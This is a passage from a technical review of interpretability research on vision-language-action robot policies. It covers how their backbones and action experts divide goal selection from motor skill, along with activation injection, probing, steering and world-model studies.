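BayesVLA, the system Xu and colleagues present in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, follows the template most literally when it picks up an object. A pretrained network proposes many possible grasps without seeing the instruction, and a second network selects the one that best fits the words. An engineer can check whether any proposed grasp was on the ketchup. If none was, the problem is in perception or skill, and if the second network rejected a good one, the problem is in how it matched words to the scene. The separation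 is weaker after the grasp. The network that generates the remaining movement first learns without language, and added layers then let the instruction influence it. Xu and colleagues warn that the language part may also learn a shortcut unless the instructions are varied.

*LangForce* keeps a single policy and changes the training objective. It rewards the network when its representation of the action helps to predict the instruction, beyond what the image already reveals:

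$$\log p(\ell\mid a,v)-\log p(\ell\mid v).$$

Averaged over the data, this difference is the mutual information $I(a;\ell\mid v)$, so the same bound applies. If every scene has only one task, the method can in principle gain nothing. With the more varied BridgeDataV2 and Fractal recordings, it raised success in SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%.

In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply the two-stage idea to a full VLA. They first train the action expert on images and movements, with the instructions hidden and the backbone frozen. They then add layers that receive the instruction and train the whole network. They argue that an action expert starting from random parameters will learn the vision shortcut even when it is given the instructions, and that its training signal will also damage the backbone's understanding of language.

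The clearest support comes from a simulated task in which each scene has four objects and the instruction determines which one to pick up. With unfamiliar objects, the same network succeeded 56% of the time without the first stage and 84% with it. On a real robot, APT picked and placed unfamiliar objects in 17 of 20 trials, compared with 11 of 20 for π0.5.

APT's advantage on LIBERO-PRO is less certain. Xu and colleagues report that π0.5 succeeded in at most 1% of trials with new tasks in each suite, while their best version succeeded in 12% to 62%. The π0.5 figures may result from the error in LIBERO-PRO's code that Chen and colleagues corrected. When Zhang and colleagues ran both policies on new tasks in three suites, APT succeeded in 30.9% of trials and π0.5 in 29.6%. With moved objects, APT did worse (18.8% against 31.7%). The first stage seems to help when the training data already require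 the policy to use the instruction, but it does not reliably make the policy follow the instruction in LIBERO's familiar scenes.

Physical Intelligence took another approach with π0.7, whose prompt can include a command, the subtasks and images described earlier, and labels that describe how well a recorded attempt went. The labels let the company train on failures and mediocre demonstrations without teaching the policy to treat them all as good examples. They also help the policy predict movements. If half the recordings in a scene show a careful attempt and half a poor one, the image alone may not be enough to determine which kind of movement to predict, and the label can supply up to 1 bit of information about it.

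Physical Intelligence reports that π0.7 follows varied instructions in unfamiliar environments, including tasks with several steps and different kitchen appliances, and that it folded laundry with a type of robot for which it had no training data on that task. Success in an unfamiliar kitchen is better evidence of instruction following than success in a practised LIBERO scene, because the policy has had no chance to associate that kitchen with one task. But when the command, the subtask and the image all indicate the same target, an engineer cannot tell from a success which of them determined the robot's choice. The engineer could find out by giving conflicting inputs, such as asking for ketchup while supplying an image of the soup in the basket.

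## The vision-language backbone and the action expert

Many VLAs combine a vision-language backbone, which learned from web data what ketchup looks like, with an action expert, which learned from demonstrations how to move an arm. The goal may therefore be in the backbone and the skill in the action expert. If so, an arm that fetches soup instead of ketchup would need a repair to its backbone, and one that drops the ketchup would need a repair to its action expert.

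Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, ran more than 420,000 trials on six policies and concluded that the split between backbone and expert is real, but they use a different rule for diagnosing failures. They suspect the expert when a robot goes confidently to the wrong place, and the backbone when it never commits to a movement. By this rule, the fault in the soup example lies with the expert.

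### How the two parts connect

Policies differ in how much of the backbone the action expert can read. The table compares four that Grant and colleagues tested.

| Policy | Backbone | What generates the actions | What it reads from the backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | PaliGemma, 18 layers | Expert with 18 layers, 50 actions at once | Keys and values from every layer |
| SmolVLA | SmolVLM2, 32 layers | Expert with 32 layers, half as wide, 50 actions at once | Keys and values, in every other expert layer |
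| GR00T N1.5 | Eagle up to its 12th layer, then 4 added layers | Expert with 16 layers, 16 actions at once | One final set of vectors, in every other expert layer |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Llama 2, 32 layers | Small output network, 8 actions at once | Final activations of the action tokens, which pass through the backbone itself |

In π0.5, image and instruction tokens exchange information in both directions, and the action tokens then read from them, as *Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?* (2026) describes. At each connection, an action token with query vector $q$ receives

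$$\sum_j w_j v_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)},$$

where $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of token $j$, and $d$ is the length of the key vector. Unlike TiPToP's formula, this sum has no slot reserved for the target.

OpenVLA-OFT has no separate action expert. Words, image patches and action tokens all pass through the same 32 layers, so an experimenter has no boundary at which to separate a goal from a skill.

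### Replaying one task during another

To find out what the activations contain, Grant and colleagues used activation injection. They recorded a successful run of task A and wrote its activations over those of task B, in B's scene and with B's instruction, at every time step $t$:

$$H_t^{B,(\ell)}\leftarrow H_t^{A,(\ell)}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer. For π0.5, the main experiment overwrote the last two layers of the action expert (16 and 17, counting from 0) at all 50 action positions. If the arm only repeats the movement from scene A, the overwrite has not transferred a goal.

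To score the result, they compared the direction of each action with the corresponding actions in ordinary runs of A and B:

$$\Delta_t=\cos(a_t^{\text{injected}},a_t^{A})-\cos(a_t^{\text{injected}},a_t^{B}).$$

A positive $\Delta_t$ means that the action was more like task A. The override rate leaves out near-ties, where the two similarities differ by at most 0.05:

$$\text{override rate}=\Pr\big[\Delta_t>0.05\;\big|\;|\Delta_t|>0.05\big].$$

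| Policy | Override rate, ties left out | Override rate, ties counted | Success on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | not reported | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

Ties hardly matter for π0.5, but they change the result for X-VLA, a policy that pairs an image-and-text encoder with a 24-layer action transformer. About 60% of its steps were ties, so the 99.8% rate applies only to the other 40%. For GR00T N1.5, the choice of measure matters more than ties. When Grant and colleagues compared the velocity of the robot's hand instead of the action vectors, the rate with ties counted was 6.7%, and only 5.6% of steps were ties. Injection reliably stopped GR00T from completing task B, but it is doubtful that injection made the robot perform task A.

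SmolVLA's 52.1% isn't comparable with π0.5's 99.6% either. It averages two experiments, one that overwrote the expert (78.6%) and one that overwrote the backbone (25.6%). The intervention on SmolVLA was also weaker, because it replaced only what one part of each layer adds to the activations and left the rest unchanged. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way its two networks alternate, but the weaker intervention may explain some of it.

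Random vectors of the same size did not have this effect. On π0.5, they produced an override rate of 45.5% in 200 trials, which is close to chance, so the content of the recording matters. The effect also grows with the recording's weight, $\alpha$. Grant and colleagues blended live and recorded activations as $(1-\alpha)h_{\text{live}}+\alpha h_{\text{recorded}}$ and classified 35 trials at each weight. None followed task A at $\alpha=0$, 4 did at 0.25, and 34 did at 0.5. The blending happens in two successive layers, so at $\alpha=0.5$ the recording's final share is $1-(1-0.5)^2=75\%$ if the last layer is roughly linear.

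### How injection cuts off live vision

Grant and colleagues concluded that π0.5 has "coordinate-bound motor programs", meaning movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace. They tested this on a real UR10e arm, for which they had fine-tuned π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks, including putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a gray block on a blue one. When they gave the toy instruction but injected the recording from the block task, the arm stacked the blocks in all 26 trials. When they gave the block instruction and injected the recording from the toy task, it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 trials. In the other eight, the arm reached for the toy and diverged from the toy task only after the gripper failed to hold it. The arm never performed the uninstructed task in 49 trials without injection, and did so once in 48 trials with random vectors injected.

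They then moved the object 10–15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position. If another block was there, the arm picked it up and stacked the wrong colour. Without injection, the same policy reached the moved object, much as π0.5 followed an object that Chen and colleagues had moved 10 cm in simulation.

The conflict disappears once one works out what the injection does to flow matching. Let $v_k$ be the direction that π0.5 predicted at the $k$th of its ten steps in the recorded run, $\epsilon_A$ the starting noise of that run and $a_A$ the action it produced:

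$$a_A=\epsilon_A+\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}v_k.$$

Layer 17 is the expert's last layer, so overwriting it at every action position fixes the predicted directions. A run with new starting noise $\epsilon_B$ then gives

$$a_{\text{injected}}=\epsilon_B+\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}v_k=a_A+(\epsilon_B-\epsilon_A).$$

The current camera image does not appear in this formula. The network still processes the image, but the injection discards the result before it can affect the movement. On the UR10e, Grant and colleagues also reused the recorded noise, which makes the last term zero and reproduces the recorded action exactly. (In simulation they did not, and in two test draws the error was larger than the action itself.)

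A policy that tracked objects perfectly would also go to the old position under this injection. The displaced-object trials therefore show that the expert's last layers contain a complete movement, but not whether the policy produced it by locating the toy or by relying on the toy's usual position. Grant and colleagues write that the fixed coordinates belong to the injected program, which is a narrower claim than saying the policy's own behaviour is bound to coordinates.

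Two other results fit this reading. Fine-tuning π0.5 on a tenth of the data left override at 54 of 54 trials, as expected if the injection copies the output regardless of how the policy was trained. With the recorded steps shuffled, the override rate on one π0.5 checkpoint was still 87.0%. A shuffled recording can hardly guide an arm along a coherent route to an object, so a high override rate does not by itself mean that the robot carried out task A.

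Policies are also brittle without injection. On one LIBERO-Long task, π0.5 failed in all 25 starting layouts from one range of random seeds but succeeded in 23 and 20 of 25 from the neighbouring ranges. Such failures may come from remembered positions or from misperceiving certain layouts, and the injection experiments can't distinguish these two causes.

### Restoring a goal in the backbone

The arm reached for the wrong places when Grant and colleagues replaced activations in SmolVLA's action expert with those from another task, and mostly stalled until time ran out when they did the same to its backbone. They take this as evidence that the backbone selects the goal and the expert generates the movement. But replacing one goal with another should redirect the robot, and damage to the backbone would also be expected to make it stall. The activations written into the backbone also contained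 information from images of the wrong scene.

Linear probes provide only modest support for the idea that the backbone represents the task more clearly than the expert does. A probe for π0.5's current task was 76.4% accurate at the backbone's best layer and 66.4% at the expert's best layer. At the last layer of each network, the expert's accuracy was 62.6%, which was 6.3 points below the backbone's.

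The expert's information about the task may not control the robot's movement. Grant and colleagues identified the 20 of 1,024 dimensions in the expert's last layer that best distinguished the tasks, and replaced only those with values from another task. On three of five task pairs, the robot still completed its original task every time. Replacing all 1,024 dimensions made the robot fail completely on four of the five pairs.

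Experiments with missing instructions give better evidence about the backbone. With an empty instruction, π0.5's success rate fell from 92.6% to 5.8% on LIBERO-Goal and from 91.0% to 31.6% on LIBERO-Object. SmolVLA succeeded in none of 500 trials on LIBERO-Object, while OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 96.0%. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reported in an early abstract that empty instructions left success unchanged and that language was "read but not used". The later tables contradict this for most combinations of policy and suite.

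A policy can depend on the words of an instruction without understanding the sentence. When the instruction was "do not" followed by the task, π0.5 still performed the task in 96.7% of 30 trials. If the backbone passes a goal to the action expert, that goal evidently omits the negation.

Grant and colleagues then tried to supply the goal directly. They replaced the instruction with meaningless function words of the same length, recorded how the backbone's activations differed from those under the true instruction, and added the difference back. In the simplest version, they averaged it over the instruction's positions, which gives one unit vector $u$ for each task, and changed the activation $h_i$ at each position to

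$$h_i\leftarrow h_i+\rho\,\lVert h_i\rVert\,u,$$

where $\rho$ sets the strength. With this edit at layer 2 of PaliGemma, π0.5 completed the chosen LIBERO-Goal task in 113 of 150 trials. It managed 12 with the filler alone, 6 with a random vector and 2 with the vector for another task. All ten tasks share one scene, so the vector determined which of them the robot performed.

Other policies needed a different version of the edit. Adding a separate difference at each position produced 93 successes in 100 trials with GR00T N1.5, 50 in 90 with X-VLA, and 26 in 50 with SmolVLA. SmolVLA succeeded in 44 of 50 trials when the experimenters instead copied in the true instruction's activations. The edit had little effect on OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeded in 8 of 30 trials with it and 6 without it.

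The edit therefore restored the task on four of five architectures, but under easy conditions. Grant and colleagues computed each edit in the scene where they used it, for a task the policy already performed well, and with no competing instruction. Copying the true instruction's activations back into an early layer is also similar to typing the instruction.

The result still undermines their diagnostic rule. If an edit to the backbone can make π0.5 carry out any of several tasks competently, a wrong goal in the backbone can send the arm confidently to the wrong object. An engineer who sees that behaviour has no good reason to suspect the action expert first.

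### From an object's name to its place

The backbone may also do some of the work that Grant and colleagues assign to the expert. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) traces how π0.5 and two other VLAs, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, use an object's name to find its location. The experimenters used scenes with two household objects and swapped the objects' positions.

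Suppose the soup is on the left, the ketchup is on the right and the user asks for soup. The experimenters copy activations into this run from a second run, in which the objects have swapped places and the user asks for ketchup, so the target is again on the left. If the copied activations encode the target's location, the arm goes left. If they encode the target's name, the arm goes right, where the ketchup is in the first run.

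They measured the predicted path of the robot's hand before the change ($\tau_o$), after it ($\tau_p$), and in a normal run in the same scene with a request for the other object ($\tau_r$):

$$E=\frac{\langle \tau_p-\tau_o,\;\tau_r-\tau_o\rangle}{\lVert \tau_r-\tau_o\rVert^2}.$$

An $E$ of 0 means the patch did not move the path towards the other object, and an $E$ of 1 means it moved the path all the way. Copying the activations for the object's name in the backbone's early layers could redirect the hand to the newly named object at its current position. But when the experimenters replaced the expert's input from the backbone, $E$ stayed between −0.022 and 0.022. Replacing this input did redirect the hand when the two runs had targets in different places. In π0.5, replacing one layer of the input then gave an $E$ of over 0.35, and replacing three adjacent layers gave over 0.70.

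The backbone apparently converts "ketchup" into something like "on the right", perhaps a coordinate or a rough plan for the movement, before passing information to the expert. The expert therefore receives a location, which the backbone can work out again from each new image, and does not have to find the object itself. This would also explain how an uninjected policy follows a toy that has been moved, although the experimenters tested only the first moment of each episode.

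The expert seems to need little else from the backbone. On a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 67 of 100 trials when its expert could read only layers 14 to 16, and in 64 of 100 when it could read all 18. An engineer could use this to narrow down the cause of a failure. If the name selects the ketchup but the expert receives the soup's location, the error is in how the backbone connects the name with the image.

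### When the expert misreads the backbone

The two networks can also fail to work together even when the backbone still distinguishes the tasks. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied the effect of rewording instructions from LIBERO-Goal. VLA-Adapter, a policy with a lightly fine-tuned backbone and a separate action network, succeeded in 98.2% of trials with the original wording and 46.82% with new wordings.

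In a paired test, researchers gave the policy a paraphrased instruction but, just before the last block of the action network, replaced the backbone's output with its output for the original wording. Success rose from 60% to 96%. They then found 32 directions in the activations that separated paraphrases from original wordings. Removing these directions on tasks not used to find them raised success from 55% to 90% in 20 trials.

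Yin and Zhang blame the action network for misusing a task that the backbone had identified correctly. An engineer could use the same results to blame the backbone for representing one task in several ways, since correcting its output was enough to fix the behaviour. The two networks learned to work together on a few fixed sentences, and neither has a specification it could violate.

π0.5 had less trouble with paraphrases, with 73.60% success. Yin and Zhang also built a version with a second text encoder. Giving its usual backbone the instruction for another task lowered success from 75.59% to 2.88%, while giving the wrong instruction only to the second encoder left it at 74.0%. In this suite, π0.5's task clearly depends on what its backbone receives.

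Some designers create the split through training. In APT, Xu and colleagues trained the expert on images and movements before adding instructions. On a real robot, π0.5 often hesitated before grasping a familiar pepper among objects of similar height, while APT largely avoided this. The difference suggests that some skill can be in the expert. However, the two policies differ in other ways, and APT's later training changed the whole network.

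### Language inside the action expert

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for effects of language inside the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from LIBERO-Long demonstrations and changed the instructions by substituting synonyms, more general words, opposite directions ("left" for "right"), or names of absent objects, or by removing all the words.

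To measure a layer's role by activation patching, they ran the policy with the altered instruction, put back that layer's original activation and recorded the change in the flow-matching loss $M$:

$$\text{effect}(\ell)=M(a_\ell\leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{original}})-M(a_\ell^{\text{altered}}).$$

This takes a separate run for every layer. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient of the loss:

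$$\text{effect}(\ell)\approx(a_\ell^{\text{original}}-a_\ell^{\text{altered}})^\top\nabla_{a_\ell^{\text{altered}}}M.$$

In GR00T N1.7, the estimated effects were concentrated in roughly the first ten of the expert's 32 layers and alternated in a pattern that matches the expert's connections to the backbone. In π0.5, they appeared in the earliest layers, around layer 6, and after layer 12. Reversed directions had the largest estimated effects in the early layers of both policies, while names of absent objects had little effect, as one would expect from a policy that infers the object from the scene.

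The map for π0.5 is unreliable. When Wulff and Cangelosi checked the estimates with activation patching, the correlation was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods gave opposite signs for the effect. Activation patching did confirm that early layers respond to language. This seems to conflict with the narrow band of layers 14 to 16 in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, but the experiments measured different things. Any alteration of the movement can change the loss, while $E$ measures only a shift from one object's location to another's.

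These results are compatible with the split but do not test it. Both experts receive the instruction only through the backbone, so language can affect the movement only by affecting them somewhere. Wulff and Cangelosi also compared every prediction with the original demonstration. If "left plate" is changed to "right plate" in the instruction, the loss may rise because the model correctly predicts a movement to the right plate or because it predicts an incoherent one. They acknowledge that distinguishing these explanations would require trials with a moving robot or with a correct movement to compare against.

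### The three tests, policy by policy

The table applies the tests for a separable goal to the main interventions. "Not tested" means the experiment could not have shown a success or a failure.

| Policy and intervention | Redirection | Transfer to new scenes | Preserved competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, task vector added to the backbone | Yes, among LIBERO-Goal tasks | Not tested | 113 of 150 |
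| π0.5, object's name replaced in the backbone | Yes, in the first predicted movement | Yes, when two objects swap places | Not tested |
| π0.5, expert's last layers replaced | Yes, to a recorded movement | No | Only if the objects stand where they stood in the recording |
| GR00T N1.5, differences added to the backbone | Yes, among LIBERO-Goal tasks | Not tested | 93 of 100 |
| X-VLA, differences added to the backbone | Partly, among LIBERO-Goal tasks | Not tested | 50 of 90 |
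| SmolVLA, instruction's activations restored in the backbone | Unclear | Not tested | 44 of 50 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, differences added to the shared network | No | Not tested | 8 of 30, against 6 without the edit |

π0.5 comes closest to having a separable goal, and the best candidate is the representation of the object's name in the early backbone. It passes the redirection and transfer tests, but only in a predicted movement at the start of an episode. The task vector leads to completed tasks, but only in the scene where Grant and colleagues computed it. Nobody has yet combined the two by computing a vector for "ketchup" in one kitchen, adding it in another while the user asks for soup, and checking whether the arm delivers the ketchup.

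GR00T N1.5 does at least as well as π0.5 on completed tasks, but there is no comparable evidence of transfer. For SmolVLA, even redirection is uncertain. Grant and colleagues tested it on LIBERO-Object, where each scene has its own usual task, so the edit may have switched that task back on without selecting between targets.

OpenVLA-OFT's failure is harder to interpret. The policy needs the instruction on LIBERO-Goal, so information about the task must reach the output. The edits covered only a few layers, with three trials per task, and may have missed that information. The two jobs might also be split by depth, with early layers identifying the target and late layers shaping the movement. Grant and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT and the original OpenVLA, which outputs actions as tokens, had nearly identical activations in layers 1 to 15 and differed most in the last layer. But OpenVLA-OFT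 has no boundary between two networks, so an engineer would have to find out where one job ends and the other begins.

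## Reading perception, beliefs and features inside the policy

An engineer can attribute a robot's failure to its goal only after ruling out misperception and false belief. In TiPToP, the object labels and the 3D model show how the robot interpreted the scene. A VLA produces no such record, so researchers have tried to recover this information from its activations.

### What probes recover from OpenVLA

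In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the original OpenVLA. They ran the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks until they had five successful episodes of each. At every time step, detectors in the simulator recorded which of 224 statements about objects (such as "the bowl is on the plate") and 12 statements about the action (such as "the gripper holds the bowl") were true. OpenVLA has 33 hidden states, one for the input embeddings and one for each of its 32 layers. For each hidden state, one probe predicted which object statements were true, and another did the same for the action statements.

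Accuracy was above 90% in most layers for both object facts and action facts. Lu and colleagues did not find that object facts appeared in earlier layers than action facts, although they had expected this.

Some of their controls were good. They assigned whole episodes to either training or testing, so a probe could not score well by having seen a nearly identical frame. They also removed statements that were true in less than 1% or more than 99% of frames. However, they did not balance true and false frames for the remaining statements, so if a statement is true in 5% of frames, a probe that always answers "false" is 95% accurate.

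The bigger problem for diagnosis is that the robot succeeded in every episode. To find a false belief, researchers would need episodes in which the robot gets something wrong, and then check whether the probe's output matches the world or the robot's mistake. The statement closest to a goal, that the arm should move towards the plate, is also hard to interpret. In the example Lu and colleagues illustrate, it is true once the gripper holds the bowl, so a probe could predict it from the gripper's state alone.

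Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, tested whether the activations also contain information about what will happen next. They summarised each scene as $e_t$, the average of its image-patch embeddings, and trained probes to predict the change over the next $K$ steps:

$$\Delta e=e_{t+K}-e_t .$$

The experiment used 400 episodes from the four LIBERO suites and scored the probes by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The best probes scored between 0.52 and 0.67 when predicting thirty steps ahead, but between 0.09 and 0.18 one step ahead, because so little changes in one step that noise dominates.

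A probe can learn a pattern that the network itself does not represent, so Molinari and colleagues trained the same kinds of probe on the raw embeddings as a control. Those probes did worse for every suite and every $K$. Probes trained on shuffled data could not predict anything.

Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model, which goes further than the evidence. PlaNet's world model predicts what would follow from any action the system might consider, whereas these probes predict only what comes next in episodes of LIBERO tasks. A probe could do that by learning the routines itself and using the activations to tell which routine is under way and how far along it is. That information might be easier to read from later layers than from raw embeddings. The averaging also hides what is changing in the scene, and much of the change may be the arm moving. The researchers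 acknowledge that averaging kept them from intervening on the predicted change, so they could not test whether the policy uses it.

The evidence was weaker for versions of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO. Most experiments in the previous sections used policies fine-tuned this way.

### Beliefs about the past

Some false beliefs concern things the robot can no longer see, such as ketchup that someone has put in a drawer. π0 has no memory of earlier images, but other policies also receive them. In *Present but Not Remembered*, Liao and Cao (2026) examined three of these policies: Octo-Small and Octo-Base, which see the current and previous images, and CronusVLA, which carries a summary of each earlier frame. They looked at the actions predicted for 250 pairs of consecutive observations from BridgeData V2, without moving a robot.

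A probe on Octo-Small's activations recovered the previous scene with an $R^2$ of 0.389. But consecutive frames look alike, so the probe may have been reading the present. Liao and Cao therefore took the previous scene $s_{t-1}$, subtracted what a linear probe could predict of it from the current frame, and tried to recover the rest from the activations $\phi$:

$$A_4=R^2\big(g(\phi),\;s_{t-1}-\hat s_{t-1\mid t}\big).$$

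Here $g$ is the probe. Across 81 probe settings, the best result was 0.019 for Octo-Small, 0.015 for Octo-Base and slightly below zero for CronusVLA. Almost all the information the activations hold about the previous frame is also in the current frame.

They then replaced the previous frame's activations with those from another episode and measured how far the predicted action shifted, after subtracting the shift caused by random sampling alone. At layer 4 of Octo-Small, the shift was 0.087 with a normal current image and 0.141 with a black one. By layer 6 the difference had disappeared. Blurring the current image or hiding part of it had no significant effect. Octo therefore relies more on the previous frame only when the current image shows almost nothing. CronusVLA relied less on its history when the current image was black (0.036, against 0.050 normally).

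These results cover only one step of history, and two frames taken moments apart would differ little anyway. Liao and Cao also cannot rule out that a policy stores something more abstract, such as its progress through the task.

Even so, an engineer working with a policy like Octo can usually ignore false beliefs about the past. If someone puts the ketchup in a drawer and closes it, the policy has no record of the ketchup after more than one step. When the arm then reaches for the soup, the policy probably has no belief about the ketchup.

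### Does competence require a world model?

Theory gives a reason to expect world models in capable policies. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The agent in the theorem is a policy that takes a goal as input. It can be imperfect, but its regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best achievable performance, must stay below a bound for a large set of simple goals, including goals with several steps.

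The proof recovers the model from the actions the agent takes when it is given different goals. For example, suppose a grip on a wet bottle holds 70% of the time, however carefully the robot closes its gripper. Before making 100 attempts, the robot must move left or right to bet on whether the grip will hold more than $k$ times or at most $k$ times. A competent agent bets on the likelier outcome, so it chooses "more than $k$" up to $k=69$ and "at most $k$" from $k=70$ onward. An observer can infer the 70% from the value of $k$ at which it switches, even without access to its activations.

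The theorem assumes that the agent fully observes its environment. According to *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), it also assumes a deterministic policy and a finite, communicating environment, where every state can be reached from every other. Robots violate all these assumptions. Cameras cannot see into closed drawers, π0 starts each movement from random noise, positions vary continuously, and a broken glass stays broken. The 2026 paper extends the result to partial observability and stochasticity, and shows that less general agents already contain enough information to recover a model.

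The competence condition is harder to drop. The proof supports few conclusions about a policy like π0.5, which usually did the old task when Fang and colleagues asked for a new one. π0.7's successes in unfamiliar kitchens are more promising, but success on a selection of tasks does not establish a bound on regret across a wide range of goals.

Even if a policy met the conditions, the theorem would not give an engineer a readable belief. It shows that the policy as a whole contains the information needed to simulate the environment, but it does not identify which activations store that information. The engineer must also know the agent's goal, because the method infers a world model from a policy and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the goal from a policy and a world model. If a robot brings soup when asked for ketchup, the engineer does not know which goal to assume,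 and a different assumption would yield a different world model.

### Policies that predict pictures

World-action models make some predictions visible. "World model" is a loose term, which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) traces across video generators, learned simulators and models that predict future observations together with actions. World-action models belong to the last group. *EVO-WAM* (2026) describes them as sampling a future video $\hat V$ and a sequence of actions $\hat A$ together:

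$$(\hat V_k,\hat A_k)\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid h_k,\ell),$$

where $h_k$ contains the visual context and the robot's state, and $\ell$ is the instruction.

An engineer could watch the predicted video to see what the policy expects. How much this explains depends on whether the video determines the movement. *ZimaBlue* (2026) distinguishes joint models from "imagine-then-act" systems, which first generate future images and then work out actions to produce them. If a user asks such a system for ketchup and the generated image shows soup in the basket, the error arose before the system chose a movement. The engineer could also replace the image with one of ketchup in the basket. If the arm then delivered ketchup, in this kitchen and in others, the image would pass the tests for a separable goal.

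A model that generates video and actions jointly could show ketchup in the video while the arm goes for soup. DreamZero, the policy presented in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), generates both from a shared network but decodes them separately. As the robot moves, real camera images replace the predicted ones in DreamZero's input so that errors do not accumulate. Comparing the predicted and real images can reveal a false expectation. If the predicted video showed the bottle rising with the gripper but the camera shows it still on the table, the policy wrongly expected the grip to hold.

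Other designs produce no predicted images to inspect during operation. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) includes policies that predict images only as an auxiliary training task, and others that use a video network's internal features without decoding the final video.

Even when a policy's predicted video matches its movement, the video reflects both what the policy expects to happen and what it aims to do. A clip of soup landing in the basket could come from a policy that mistook the soup for ketchup, one that was aiming for soup, or one that was predicting its own habit. In Jiang and colleagues' target-replacement trials, LingBot-VA almost always went for the original object. Because it interleaves video and action tokens, its predicted frames in such trials could show whether it also expected to fetch that object.

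### Steering motion

Researchers have changed features in VLAs as well as read them, and most of the features they changed affect how the arm moves.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, worked with the small feed-forward network in each transformer layer. Its output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\text{FFN}(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i .$$

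The input $x$ affects only the weights $f_i$. Each vector $w_i$ can be converted into a ranking of the words it makes more likely, so the researchers could collect vectors whose top words relate to "fast" or "up". They then held the weights of a chosen group of vectors at a constant value while the robot worked.

In LIBERO-Long, OpenVLA's hand moved 27.73% further on average with "fast" vectors switched on than with "slow" ones. The effect varied a lot between settings, and in at least one it was slightly negative. Häon and colleagues also report steering π0-FAST on a real UR5 arm, using demonstrations that varied in speed or height without labels for either. These experiments changed only how the robot moved, not which object it moved towards.

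*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) defines reading a feature separately from changing it. A feature is observable at a layer if a single map recovers its value from the activations for every input. It is controllable if a single map can move it into a desired range by altering the activations, again for every input. Requiring one map to work for every input resembles the transfer test for a separable goal. Neither definition requires the robot to remain competent, so competence has to be measured separately.

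Their observer is a linear probe, $\hat\xi=W^\top x+b$, where $x$ is the average of the activations over all tokens. If the reading is below the minimum $\xi_{\min}$, the controller adds the smallest vector that corrects it:

$$u=(\xi_{\min}-\hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2}.$$

If the observer reads a gripper height of 6 cm and the minimum is 10 cm, adding $u$ raises the reading by exactly 4 cm. The arm itself may not rise by 4 cm, because the policy may not use the direction that the observer reads. In tests with π0.5 in LIBERO and on a real robot, the robot kept to such constraints better with the controller and retained its task performance.

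These changes mainly affected motion, although the definition of a feature also includes the identity of the object the robot handles, and Grant and colleagues list the study as intervening on objects too. Changing the object would be closer to changing a goal, but it would still need the control from the two-cup example, since the network might have misidentified one object as the other.

### Memorised features and the missing goal

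In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find features, rather than starting with a chosen property as the studies of steering and linear observers did. They trained SAEs on OpenVLA and on eight layers of π0.5, four in its backbone and four in its action expert.

To sort thousands of features into general and memorised ones, they measured the share of episodes in which each feature activates, how often it switches on within an episode and how long it stays on. They labelled a random sample by hand and trained a classifier on these measurements to label the rest. A general feature might switch on briefly whenever the gripper closes on something, in many scenes. A memorised feature typically stays on for a long stretch of a few nearly identical episodes.

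The large majority of the features were memorised. Fine-tuning on small datasets made memorisation worse, while training on the larger and more varied DROID dataset, or with knowledge insulation, produced more general features. Strengthening a general feature changed the robot's behaviour in a way consistent with the feature's label, across tasks and scenes. The clearest examples concern motions such as grasping and carrying, so these features seem to be parts of a skill. The study does not show that any of them redirects the arm from one object to another.

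The sorting method could also overlook a goal. A feature that meant "the target is ketchup" should stay on from the beginning of an episode until the delivery, and only when the user has asked for ketchup. In a suite of ten tasks, it would be on in about a tenth of the episodes. Swann and colleagues found that general features typically cover 20% to 90% of episodes and switch on more than once in each, so the classifier might label a ketchup goal as memorised. A person looking at the LIBERO-Object episodes could hardly tell a goal from memorisation either, because requests for ketchup always come with the same kind of scene. It would be better to look for goals in varied data such as DROID.

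### Changing the target in OpenVLA

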